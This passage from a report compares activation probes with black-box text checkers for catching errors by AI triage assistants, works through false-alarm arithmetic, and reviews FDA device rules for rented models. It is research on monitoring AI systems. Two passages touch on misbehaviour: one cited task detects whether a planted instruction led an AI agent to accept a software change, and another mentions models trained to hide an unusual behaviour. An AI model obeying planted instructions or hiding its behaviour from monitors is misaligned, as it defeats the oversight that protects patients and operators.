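The headline AUROC of 0.86 still overstates how well the checker would perform at a triage desk. It pools 20 benchmarks of very different difficulty, so a checker can score higher by recognizing that an answer belongs to a hard benchmark. Within single benchmarks, the average was 0.793. It was 0.653 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.671 on chemistry questions. Hayes and colleagues also told the checker which benchmark each question came from and which model had answered. Without those labels, the pooled figure fell to 0.813.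 On the 397 questions that some models got right and others got wrong, the checker's AUROC was 0.726 when comparing answers to the same question.

Hayes and colleagues did not compare Pinocchio with probes on the models that wrote the answers, and five of the seven models in Pinocchio's training data are closed. They did train a small classifier on Pinocchio's own activations, which raised AUROC on validation data from 0.859 to 0.878. A manufacturer that runs Pinocchio could do the same without asking anyone for access.

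*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) controlled for training more directly. The researchers predicted whether an AI agent using websites was on course to fail partway through a task. Their monitor used only visible behavior, such as repeated clicks, error messages and how much the agent's plans varied across repeated queries. They compared it with one trained on token probabilities and with several simpler uncertainty scores.

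The monitor of visible behavior matched or beat the best alternative in all 15 comparisons (five models and three measures) on tasks from live websites, and in 9 of 15 on a second benchmark. GPT-5.2 was one of the exceptions on the second benchmark, where its token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.722 and the best set of visible signals gave 0.676. Pan and colleagues also fitted their own type of classifier to the simpler scores, to see whether training explained the result. Those scores still produced a lower AUROC than visible behavior in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. The study tested grey-box signals but not activations.

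### What probes save in computation

McKenzie and colleagues trained two kinds of detector for high-stakes conversations, such as someone asking a chatbot for medical advice. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B and fine-tuned separate language models on the text of the same synthetic conversations. They also prompted models of up to 70 billion parameters to do the task without fine-tuning.

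Across six test datasets, the best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They performed as well as text monitors with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, using about a millionth of the computation. The largest prompted models did better than the probes. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the best probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55 percent.

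Training on as few as 32 examples from the deployment setting noticeably improved the probes, and with more examples they overtook the best prompted monitor. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the fine-tuned text monitors the same extra examples, so part of the probes' gain may come from the added data rather than from access to activations.

GPT-4o labeled every conversation from its text alone. A detector could not have scored higher by picking up something absent from the text, so this design was unlikely to reveal an advantage unique to activations. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states can be detected only from inside the model.

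The saving in computation from probes is well supported, and it grows when probes are combined with text monitors. A probe can score every conversation and pass only the uncertain ones to a text monitor, which matched the performance of some of the text monitors alone with a half to a third of the computation. But this estimate assumes that whoever uses the probe is already running the model and can read its activations without extra computation. That is true of a vendor handling millions of conversations. A hospital with a few hundred triage cases a day has less to gain, because a text checker with 0.8 billion parameters needs only about 1 percent as much computation per token as a 70-billion-parameter model. The saving is therefore a good reason for vendors to use probes, but a weaker reason for regulators to require them.

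### Whether the activations must come from the model that answered

A manufacturer that cannot read the vendor's activations can read those of an open-weight model on its own servers. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested how much worse this substitute is at predicting errors. They asked three open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, questions from three factual and two mathematical datasets and graded the answers. Then they trained probes to predict whether a given model, such as Llama, would answer a question correctly. One probe read Llama's activations as it processed the question, and another read the activations of a different model, such as Gemma, as it processed the same question.

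On mathematics, probes on other models predicted a model's errors as well as probes on the model itself, for all three models. On factual questions, they did so for two of the three. This is because models tend to fail on the same questions. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of the factual questions, so a signal that Gemma will fail is usually also a signal that Llama will.

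Ashuach and colleagues then scored the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations had an advantage of about 5 percent on factual questions, for every model and dataset, but still had none on mathematics. The factual advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that it reflects whether that model retrieved the fact. All the probes did much worse on these questions than on the full sets.

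The triage assistant's manufacturer might therefore catch most predictable errors with a model of its own. It would be more likely to miss errors caused by gaps in the rented model's knowledge, such as a drug interaction that only the manufacturer's model has learned. The three models were also similar in size, and a small open model and a leading commercial one may fail on fewer of the same questions.

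Obeso and colleagues' cross-model test suggests the same conclusion, because the loss of 0.02 to 0.04 was much smaller than the gap between their probes and the entropy measures in long answers.

### Original activations against reruns on altered text

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only the text it processed. In their main experiment, a model read a personal story and judged whether the writer was in the wrong. They ran every question with and without a hint favoring one answer, and kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer when the hint was present. The monitor had to determine from the hinted run alone whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

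The monitor was a set of small adapters that switched on only after the model had answered. It used the intermediate results stored from the conversation to answer yes or no to the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" To check that the monitor could use information absent from the text, Oldfield and colleagues either added a random pattern to the activations or subtracted it. Trained monitors could identify which had been done.

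They then trained separate monitors on three kinds of rerun by the same model: one with an added instruction saying that the conversation was a replay, one with the whole exchange pasted word for word into a single message, and one with a paraphrase of the story. Every monitor had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table gives the AUROC for each monitor and for two baselines, which are the gap between the probabilities of the two possible answers and the model's own untrained reply to the monitor's question.

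| Source of the signal | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Rerun with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Rerun as a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Rerun on a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own reply | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

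The original activations' gain over the best of the three reruns was largest for Qwen3 32B, at 0.014. For Gemma 4 12B it was 0.004, with a 95 percent confidence interval that included zero. The advantage is small but probably real. Oldfield and colleagues repeated the comparison with two of the models on a second task, detecting whether a planted instruction had made an AI agent accept a software change. The interval lay entirely above zero in 21 of 24 comparisons across both tasks.

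A gain of 0.014 also removes a larger share of ranking errors when AUROC is already high. The monitor would put 4.4 pairs in every 100 in the wrong order at an AUROC of 0.956, compared with 3 at 0.97, so the original activations remove roughly a third of the errors.

The benefit was often larger on unstable examples, the 13 to 17 percent of test examples where paraphrasing the story changed whether the hint made a difference. All the monitors did worse on these examples, but those using the original activations had the highest average AUROC for every model. Answer probabilities, which looked strong overall, became much less reliable. For one model, their AUROC was 0.275 lower on the unstable examples than on the stable ones. In triage, a monitor would be especially useful for the equivalent case, a patient whom the assistant calls "urgent" when the nurse types "jaw pain and nausea" and "routine"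 when she types "nausea with an aching jaw".

All three reruns used the model that had given the original answer, so the figure of 0.014 does not show that outsiders can do without that model. A manufacturer with only an API cannot read the activations from any of these reruns. The experiment measures the loss from running the original model on slightly different text, but the manufacturer has the exact text and would have to run it through a different model. The experiment also tested whether a hint had influenced an answer, and an answer can be wrong without any hint.

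The experiment also supports recomputing activations after an incident instead of storing them. Oldfield and colleagues recreated the activations of their original runs by replaying the recorded tokens. In a check on Qwen3 14B, there was almost no difference between monitors trained on recreated activations and monitors trained on live ones. They took care to keep the computing setup the same, and a vendor would probably need to do so too.

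### Tools that describe activations in words

Oldfield and colleagues cite two further studies of tools that turn activations into readable descriptions, which an inspector might find easier to use than a probe's score. Neither study found a consistent gain over text alone.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behavior from open models and tested what caused it. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could produce in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30. They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 the original conversation and a proposed edit, and asked it to predict whether the edit would change the behavior.

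In some runs, Claude could also make up to five queries to one of three tools that read the other model's activations. None of the tools improved Claude's predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings did not help. The tools sometimes gave a useful clue, but they misled the predictor or missed the relevant fact often enough to cancel the benefit. One tool's descriptions explicitly named the cause in only 0.6 percent of the cases where an edit had changed the behavior.

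*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) examines language models that describe another model's activations. An existing test of these tools asks for simple facts, such as the currency of a country mentioned in the text. On Llama, the better of two tools was right 64 percent of the time on average. Llama also scored 64 percent when given just the text and the question. On Ministral, the tool scored 61 percent, while the model given just the text and the question scored 68 percent. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected what the describing model knew, even when the model under study did not know it.

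Neither study trained a probe to detect wrong answers, so neither contradicts the results for probes. Karvonen and colleagues also note that the same kinds of tool helped in earlier tests, where researchers had trained a model to hide an unusual behavior. But a regulator that obtained activations and a general-purpose tool for reading them might learn little more than it could from the conversation alone.

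### How much of the advantage survives

Comparisons in which both methods learned from labels come closest to isolating how much the vendor's own activations help detect errors. Ashuach and colleagues found little or no difference on full test sets, and Obeso and colleagues found an AUROC advantage of 0.02 to 0.04. A reasonable estimate of the average advantage is therefore between zero and 0.04, with a larger advantage in cases where similar models disagree.

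How much that matters depends on how serious the errors are. In Obeso and colleagues' LongFact results for the larger Llama, adding adapters to the linear probe raised AUROC by 0.038. At a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, this increased the share of invented details caught from 65 to 72 percent. At the same ratio, an advantage of 0.02 to 0.04 would mean catching roughly 4 to 8 more of every 100 wrong triage suggestions, which is worth having if some of them concern heart attacks. A manufacturer might gain as much by labeling more of its own cases or by combining two black-box methods, neither of which requires the vendor's help.

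The largest uncertainty is whether these results hold for the models that manufacturers rent. In the comparisons above, the largest model with a probe was Llama 3.3 70B, and many of the models had fewer than 10 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues mention one study of a closed model, in which Tillman and Mossing found that some probes on GPT-4o outperformed prompting. Black-box checkers have a longer record on leading models because testing them requires only an API account.

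The advantage of internal access could be larger for leading models, which probably have knowledge that no small checker can match. However, Pinocchio's AUROC was only 0.024 lower on GPT-6 Astra than on Mistral 7B, a far weaker model. Settling the question would require testing a probe and a trained text checker on the same labeled answers from a leading model. Only vendors, and outsiders to whom they grant access, can currently run that test.

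## What could activation monitoring add in medical use?

Activation monitoring could help catch errors that a model makes confidently and consistently, before a nurse acts on them. There is little evidence that it would catch more of them than a good text-only checker. The few clinical comparisons cover only open models, and most use exam or other set questions instead of real consultations.

### A triage study with near-perfect probes

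In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the triage assistant. They gave two open models 400 short patient cases and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for action. A physician wrote 200 of the cases, and 132 of these contained hazards such as drug interactions, overdoses and obstetric emergencies. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people on low incomes, and only 12 of these contained hazards. Three physicians labeled every case.

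A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1 percent sensitivity), with 84.4 percent specificity. Steerling-8B, which is designed to route its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards, with 69.5 percent specificity.

Basu and colleagues then trained linear probes on Qwen's activations to predict the physicians' hazard labels. They averaged the activations over all the tokens in a case, trained a probe at each of the 28 layers, and tested it on held-out cases. The AUROC ranged from 0.954 to 0.982 and was highest at layer 23. They concluded that the model has nearly perfect knowledge of which cases are hazardous but often fails to act on it.

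### What the 53-point gap compares

The paper reports a 53-percentage-point gap between the model's knowledge and its behavior, a figure that has since entered the debate over mandatory access. The figure comes from subtracting Qwen's sensitivity, 0.451, from the probe's AUROC, 0.982. The two are not comparable, because sensitivity depends on a threshold and AUROC does not. If a developer set the probe's threshold so high that it caught only 45 percent of hazards, its AUROC would still be 0.982, and subtracting the probe's sensitivity from its AUROC would also give a gap of about 53 points.

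For a like-for-like comparison, researchers could set the probe's threshold to match Qwen's specificity of 84.4 percent and compare sensitivities, or have Qwen grade the urgency of each case and compare AUROCs. Basu and colleagues report neither comparison, but they give the probe's accuracy, which allows a rough one. The layer-23 probe classified 96 percent of the cases correctly, compared with 70 percent for Qwen's replies. The probe made 15 mistakes in 400 cases, so even if all 15 were missed hazards, it caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90 percent.

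The probe outperformed the replies, but the phrase search accounts for some of the difference. The prompt addressed a care coordinator, so Qwen often recommended contacting the patient's provider in words the search did not match. With a refined search, Qwen's sensitivity rose to 72.9 percent and the 53-point gap fell to 25. About 40 of the 79 hazards counted as missed were therefore probably not missed.

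The mix of cases also made the probe's task easier. The physician wrote 92 percent of the hazards but only 27 percent of the benign cases, so a classifier that recognized only the physician's writing would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must have learned more than that, but Basu and colleagues don't report its AUROC separately for the physician's cases and the real messages. Even at layer 0, the earliest layer, the AUROC was 0.96, which suggests that much of the signal comes from the words of the case rather than the model's later processing. A text classifier trained on the same labels might do about as well, but the study did not include one.

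The probe also predicts hazards, not errors. A monitor could still use it by flagging cases where the probe's score is high but the assistant suggests "routine". The closest test of error detection compared activations for hazards that Qwen caught with those for hazards it missed, and separated the two with an AUROC of 0.814. This comparison left out the benign cases that a working monitor would also have to score. Basu and colleagues also don't describe testing it on held-out cases, so the figure may be too high.

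### Four attempts to correct the missed hazards

The main aim of the study was to see whether changing a model's internals could correct its mistakes. The researchers tried four methods:

- **Concept steering** overrides the values of the 20 medical concepts in Steerling most closely linked to a type of hazard.
- **Feature steering** uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler features, and fixes the 20 features most closely linked to hazards at chosen values.
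- **Activation patching** pushes the activations at layer 22 toward those typical of hazards the model caught.
- **Separator-vector steering** does much the same at layer 23.

The table shows the most favorable setting the researchers report for each method.

| Method | Model | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | Steerling-8B | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
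| Feature steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator-vector steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering lost more detections than it gained, and it did no better than overriding random concepts in the setting where the researchers compared the two. Feature steering changed nothing, even though 3,695 features had a statistically significant link to hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The last two methods helped only at high strength, and at standard strength each lost as many detections as it gained.

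Even the best method left 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected. The table may also overstate the method's benefit, because it covers only hazards and does not show how many benign cases the steering turned into false alarms. Although Basu and colleagues argue that the faulty phrase search affected results with and without steering equally, they also used it to decide which hazards counted as missed when they computed the steering directions. Those directions may therefore partly reflect how Qwen phrases its advice.

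### Detecting an error without correcting it

A monitor for the triage assistant can flag a likely error and leave the correction to a doctor. If the assistant suggests "routine" for the woman with jaw pain and the monitor's score is high, the software can refer her to a doctor, who can examine her and order an ECG. Basu and colleagues themselves propose using a probe to flag likely errors for human review. Their results are therefore evidence against automatic correction through internals, but they give little reason to doubt monitoring.

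Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make the broader case in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*. They don't discuss the triage study, but their definition of "actionable" is relevant to that study's title. They call research on a model's internals actionable if it informs a decision outside that research, explicitly including when to trust an answer, override it or pass it to someone else. One of their examples is a clinician who overrides a decision-support system because it reports high uncertainty.

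Orgad and colleagues also want methods based on internals to be compared with simpler alternatives, such as prompting and fine-tuning, and tested for whether they help people make better decisions, since earlier work found that explanations do not reliably help. Basu and colleagues did neither for their probe. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that most of these methods require open weights, which rules out many of the models that a manufacturer might rent.

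### Comparisons on clinical material

The largest reported advantage for activations comes from endoscopy. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on five open vision-language models, which answer questions about images and had between 4 and 32 billion parameters. ReXTrust, a detector that reads activations from the middle layer, had an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93 and beat the best alternative on every model, by 0.095 to 0.335.

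But ReXTrust was trained on up to 2,400 labeled answers per model from the same dataset, and the eight other methods had no such training. Each image came with 12 structured questions, so a trained detector could score well partly by recognizing the harder ones. A comparison with a text-only checker trained on the same answers would have shown how much of ReXTrust's lead came from the activations.

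The endoscopy study includes a clinical example of a consistent error, the kind that repeated sampling tends to miss. Shown an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, one model answered "colon" in 8 of 10 samples. A detector that looks for contradictions between samples gave this wrong answer a reassuring score. Among all wrong answers in the study, 8.9 percent had at least 80 percent of samples in agreement. For that model, the share was 20.4 percent. Stated confidence can be just as misleading. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five of six leading vision-language models invented findings on a normal chest X-ray with near-perfect confidence.

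On written medical questions, the advantage of activations is smaller and sometimes disappears. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) paired each of 500 US medical exam questions with one right and one wrong answer. They trained probes on four open models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The mean AUROC was 0.775. Across several writing styles, the probes beat a measure of agreement between repeated answers by 0.06 to 0.11.

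A simpler grey-box method performed almost as well as the probe. The researchers asked each model whether the answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which requires no labeled examples. This method came within 0.01 of the probe on the two larger models and trailed it by 0.04 and 0.05 on the two smaller ones. A manufacturer could use it wherever the vendor still returns token probabilities. However, exam writers had written most of the wrong answers, and the study did not test mistakes that the models made themselves.

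Phillips and colleagues did test models' own answers, and black-box semantic entropy scored higher than their correctness probe. Averaged over four open models, its AUROC was 0.760 on biomedical questions, compared with 0.721 for the probe. On open-ended medical questions, the averages were 0.702 and 0.659, though each method did better on two of the four models. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so differences of this size are uncertain.

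Real patient notes are rarer in this research. *Reliable Automated Triage in Spanish Clinical Notes* (Morales-Sánchez, Montalvo and Martínez, 2026) used the records of 13,642 patients at a hospital in Madrid. The system is a small text classifier, not a generative model, and it looks for signs that a doctor might suspect HIV. It refers a patient to a physician if its probabilities are ambiguous, or if its internal representation of the patient's notes is too far from its representations of the training notes.

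The internal check contributed little. With the probability check alone, the system handled 92.6 percent of patients automatically and had an F2 score of 0.902 on them. F2 combines precision and sensitivity, with more weight on sensitivity. Adding the internal check raised the score to 0.913 and reduced the automated share to 91.3 percent, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The internal check alone scored 0.831.

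Researchers studying closed models have had to use other methods. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) used a black-box method because proprietary models did not expose token probabilities or activations. *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (2025) describes a verifier that checks a report sentence by sentence and works with any system that generates reports.

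Activation monitoring could flag an unclear question before the model answers it, a use that depends less on outperforming other error detectors. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) trained linear probes to do this for medical questions on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. If the nurse typed only "jaw pain", the assistant could ask about nausea and breathlessness before suggesting an urgency level. A text classifier could attempt the same task, but the probe adds almost no computation.

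### What the alarms would look like over 10,000 consultations

Suppose the triage assistant handles 10,000 consultations and makes 200 dangerous errors. A monitor with a sensitivity of 80 percent catches 160 of them. If its specificity is 95 percent, it also raises false alarms on 5 percent of the other 9,800 consultations, which is 490. A weaker monitor with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 65 percent raises as many false alarms and catches 130 errors, 30 fewer. Only about a quarter of the better monitor's warnings are correct, and about a fifth of the weaker one's.

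Activations alone would probably account for a difference of less than 15 percentage points. By the earlier estimate, monitoring them would catch 4 to 8 more errors per 100 than a trained text checker, or 8 to 16 more out of these 200.

Both monitors are also better than most in the clinical studies. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a sensitivity of 80 percent at this specificity corresponds to an AUROC of 0.96, and 65 percent corresponds to 0.92. The table uses the same assumption. It adds a monitor with an AUROC of 0.775, the average that Mishra and colleagues found, and shows how the results change with the hospital's threshold.

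| Specificity | False alarms | Errors caught at AUROC 0.96 | Errors caught at AUROC 0.92 | Errors caught at AUROC 0.775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 980 | 177 | 155 | 83 |
| 95 percent | 490 | 160 | 130 | 56 |
| 99 percent | 98 | 113 | 77 | 21 |

At a specificity of 95 percent, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.775 would miss nearly three-quarters of the dangerous errors, and about nine in ten of its warnings would be false. Mishra and colleagues conclude that an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 is too low for monitoring patient-facing systems.

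Precision figures from research datasets can hide this problem. In the endoscopy study, the models answered incorrectly 44 to 77 percent of the time. Lawal and colleagues expect acceptable precision from ReXTrust at a threshold that catches 80 percent of errors, but its precision would be far lower at the 2 percent error rate in the example above.

### Thresholds and alert fatigue

Alert fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore warnings after seeing too many false ones, could easily cancel out the benefit of a better monitor. If nurses dismissed one in five of the correct warnings from the monitor with 80 percent sensitivity, they would act on 128 errors, slightly fewer than the 130 they would act on if they heeded every correct warning from the weaker monitor. More warnings also require more staff time. A doctor who spent two minutes on each of the better monitor's 650 warnings would need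 about 22 hours per 10,000 consultations.

The right threshold therefore depends on who reviews the warnings and what else they have to do. Morales-Sánchez and colleagues treat it as a setting that the hospital can adjust. At the strictest setting they tested, the system handled 67.7 percent of the 1,373 test patients automatically and left about 440 for physicians to review. At the most lenient setting, it handled 91.3 percent and left about 120, but the F2 score on the automated cases fell from 0.982 to 0.913.

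A hospital could also set different thresholds for different kinds of error. Catching a possible heart attack wrongly labeled "routine" may justify many false alarms, while a sprained ankle wrongly labeled "urgent" mostly wastes time. The software could interrupt the nurse for the first kind of error and list the second for later review.

### New hospitals and different patients

A threshold that works in one hospital may fail in another, because patients differ and staff write differently. Mishra and colleagues measured the effect of writing style by training probes on textbook-style questions and testing them on the same kind of material rewritten as clinical notes, patients' questions or casual messages. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average, with the largest drop for clinical notes, which are full of fragments and abbreviations. Training on all four styles recovered about 0.06.

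The source of the questions mattered more. On a second set of exam questions, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.12. On a third, from Indian medical entrance exams, it fell by 0.21, to between 0.52 and 0.60, which is close to guessing. Rewriting the Indian questions in the style of the American ones did not help. A probe trained on one written exam can fail on another in the same subject, so a manufacturer cannot assume that a probe trained at a university hospital will work at a rural clinic.

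Testing the probes on a medical specialty absent from their training data lowered AUROC by only 0.03. But average performance ranged from 0.71 in rheumatology to 0.86 in nephrology, so an overall figure could hide weak results for some patients. The probes also tended to reject correct statements that contained a negation, which would be a serious flaw when they are applied to notes full of phrases such as "no chest pain".

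The scores were unreliable as probabilities. Before adjustment, they differed from the actual rate of correct answers by an average of 0.34. For one of the models, the best threshold ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. A hospital that used one threshold for both typed notes and patients' messages could flag nearly everything in one and almost nothing in the other.

*Calibrated?* (2026) examines how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion distort models' accuracy and confidence on medical questions. It measures confidence with semantic entropy, which can be computed from outputs alone, so the problem can also affect black-box monitors. Activation monitors can have less visible flaws. Chen (2026), in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, found that some detectors use a word's position in the answer as a shortcut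 and become less reliable when errors occur early. This could be a problem in triage, where the answer may well begin with the urgency level.

### Testing the monitor itself

A monitor that influences which patients see a doctor needs clinical testing of its own. A sensible first stage would be a silent trial, in which the monitor scores real consultations but nobody at the triage desk sees the scores. Clinicians would then review the assistant's suggestions without knowing which the monitor had flagged. They would need to include unflagged cases to find errors the monitor missed.

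Such a trial would have to be large. If 2 percent of consultations contained a dangerous error, reviewers would have to check 10,000 consultations to find about 200 errors. If the monitor caught 160 of them, its estimated sensitivity would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points. For a patient group with only 20 of the errors and the same sensitivity, the interval would be about plus or minus 17 points. Reviewing only a random sample of the unflagged consultations would reduce the work but make the estimate less precise.

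The second stage would test whether the warnings improve care. Some shifts could use the assistant alone, some with a trained text checker, and some with an activation monitor. Researchers would compare how many dangerous suggestions staff corrected, how many correct suggestions they wrongly changed, and how long patients waited. Without the text-checker shifts, a good result would support monitoring in general but would not show that the hospital needed access to the vendor's activations.

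## What do medical device rules ask when the model belongs to another company?

Device rules in both the United States and the European Union place nearly all the duties on the company that sells the finished product. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, its manufacturer must show that it is safe and effective, control changes to it and monitor its performance after sale. The model's vendor has very few direct duties to the device regulator. The FDA has begun to ask whether this arrangement suits generative AI, but its main idea for involving vendors is a voluntary, confidential file of information about the model. Neither jurisdiction's device rules require access to activations.

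### What the manufacturer must do

The amount of evidence a US manufacturer needs depends mainly on the device's risk. Class I devices carry low risk, Class II moderate and Class III high. Many Class II devices go on sale after 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new type of low- or moderate-risk device can take the De Novo route. Most Class III devices need premarket approval, which takes the most evidence.

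The Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR), in force since February 2026, governs how the manufacturer designs and makes the product. The manufacturer writes down what the device has to do, such as "put possible heart attacks in the most urgent category". It then verifies that the device meets these requirements and validates that the finished product works for its intended users. The manufacturer could verify the triage assistant with test cases and validate it in a trial with nurses, neither of which requires looking inside the language model.

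The manufacturer must evaluate the supplier of anything it buys and, where applicable, obtain the supplier's written agreement to give notice before making an important change. But the regulation exempts companies that make components of finished devices, and a vendor that only supplies a model seems to qualify for that exemption. The FDA could fault the manufacturer for relying on a vendor that gives no notice of updates, but it could not use this regulation to make the vendor give notice, let alone provide a monitoring hook.

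The manufacturer's remaining option is its contract with the model vendor. Hall Render advises companies to review these contracts for audit rights, control over versions, notice of updates and help after incidents. A manufacturer could also ask for a monitor's scores in the contract, but a small company renting a leading model may have little bargaining power.

After a device is sold, its manufacturer must investigate complaints and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. This system may miss many AI errors. If a doctor notices within minutes that "routine" was the wrong label for the woman with jaw pain, the patient is unharmed and perhaps nobody files a complaint. The American Hospital Association's earlier *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* called for updated reporting mechanisms, citing bias, hallucinations (invented statements) and model drift.

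### Updates approved in advance

A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission to change a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP), once the FDA has authorized it along with the device, lets the manufacturer make changes it can foresee without a new submission. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Such plans appeared as early as 2020, several years before Congress authorized them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

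Such a plan could cover a probe that monitors the model's activations. A probe is specific to one model version, so the manufacturer might commit to retraining it after every update and using it only if it still detects at least 80 percent of wrong suggestions on a fixed set of cases. The manufacturer would need the new version's activations to retrain and test the probe.

The update to the language model itself fits the format less well, because the vendor decides what to change and the manufacturer can't describe it a year ahead. Hall Render points out this tension between plans for predefined changes and systems that evolve in ways nobody can fully specify. A manufacturer could propose a plan that accepts any vendor update that passes a set of tests, but it is unclear whether the FDA would authorize such an open-ended plan.

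### The FDA's discussion paper of August 2026

On August 18, 2026, the FDA's device center published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither guidance nor a rule. The FDA states that it proposes no policy changes and does not indicate what evidence the agency will expect. The agency also takes no position on whether it already has legal authority for the approaches discussed in the paper.

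Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist at a law firm, thinks the ideas about design and premarket review fit within existing processes, while those about monitoring after sale may need new authority (Lenz 2026, in *Regulating a Moving Target*). Formal policy could take a long time either way. According to Covington, the FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and key guidance followed years later.

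The FDA's discussion paper starts by rating risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information that does not direct anyone, to giving information that directs an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. The second is the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics, a consulting firm that prepares FDA submissions, gives several of the agency's examples in the most detailed public account, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department ranks high. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting an order set for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke.

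The triage assistant would probably rank high on consequences and in the middle on independence, since it tells a nurse how soon a doctor should see the patient. Adding "use your clinical judgment" under each suggestion might not change its ranking, because the FDA notes that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make an output less directive. A version for patients at home might rank higher, because patients are less able to judge the advice.

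Covington notes that the FDA has not explained what scrutiny devices in each region of the grid would face or how the regions relate to Classes I to III. The grid also does not distinguish devices by whether the manufacturer can see inside the model.

### Testing the finished product

The FDA is considering an approach to premarket review that borrows from the training and licensing of doctors. The manufacturer would first run benchmarks, which are large sets of standard tests outside the clinic, and then confirm the results under realistic conditions. The manufacturer would test the device as configured for users, not the foundation model alone.

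The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover, and the manufacturer would choose those relevant to its device:

| Group | What the tests would examine |
|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies; staying within the intended use; expressing uncertainty and deferring to clinicians |
| Clinical proficiency | Medical knowledge; gathering and analyzing information; calculations such as doses; communication |
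| Generalizability | Consistent results across repeated runs and rewordings; performance in different patient groups |
| Agentic conduct | Planning, using tools and stopping for human approval before irreversible actions |

Two of the elements, uncertainty and consistency, concern the same problems as the monitors in this report. Under the uncertainty element, false confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure. Testing for consistency would expose an assistant whose answer changes when the nurse rewords the same symptoms. A manufacturer can run both tests through an API. They measure how often the device is overconfident or inconsistent overall, but don't identify which individual answers are wrong during use.

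Clinical confirmation could take five forms, in increasing order of rigor and exposure of patients:

1. The manufacturer runs the device on past patients' data.
2. It runs the device in a live clinic with the outputs hidden from staff, which the FDA calls shadow deployment.
3. Actors play patients in standardized encounters.
4. Clinicians judge the device's work on real cases.
5. Researchers conduct a prospective study, sometimes a randomized trial.

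The FDA suggests that a prospective study might not always be necessary. Where a question has no single correct answer, an evaluation could compare the device with a panel's consensus or a median clinician. Graders of the outputs, whether human or another language model, should be independent of both the manufacturer and the model developer. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that outside organizations might run parts of the assessment and maintain the test data.

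Lenz regards most of this as verification and validation under new names. Her more serious criticism is that the FDA does not discuss how a manufacturer should write design requirements for a device whose outputs vary. Without such requirements, it's hard to know what counts as passing.

### Less certainty before sale, more checking after it

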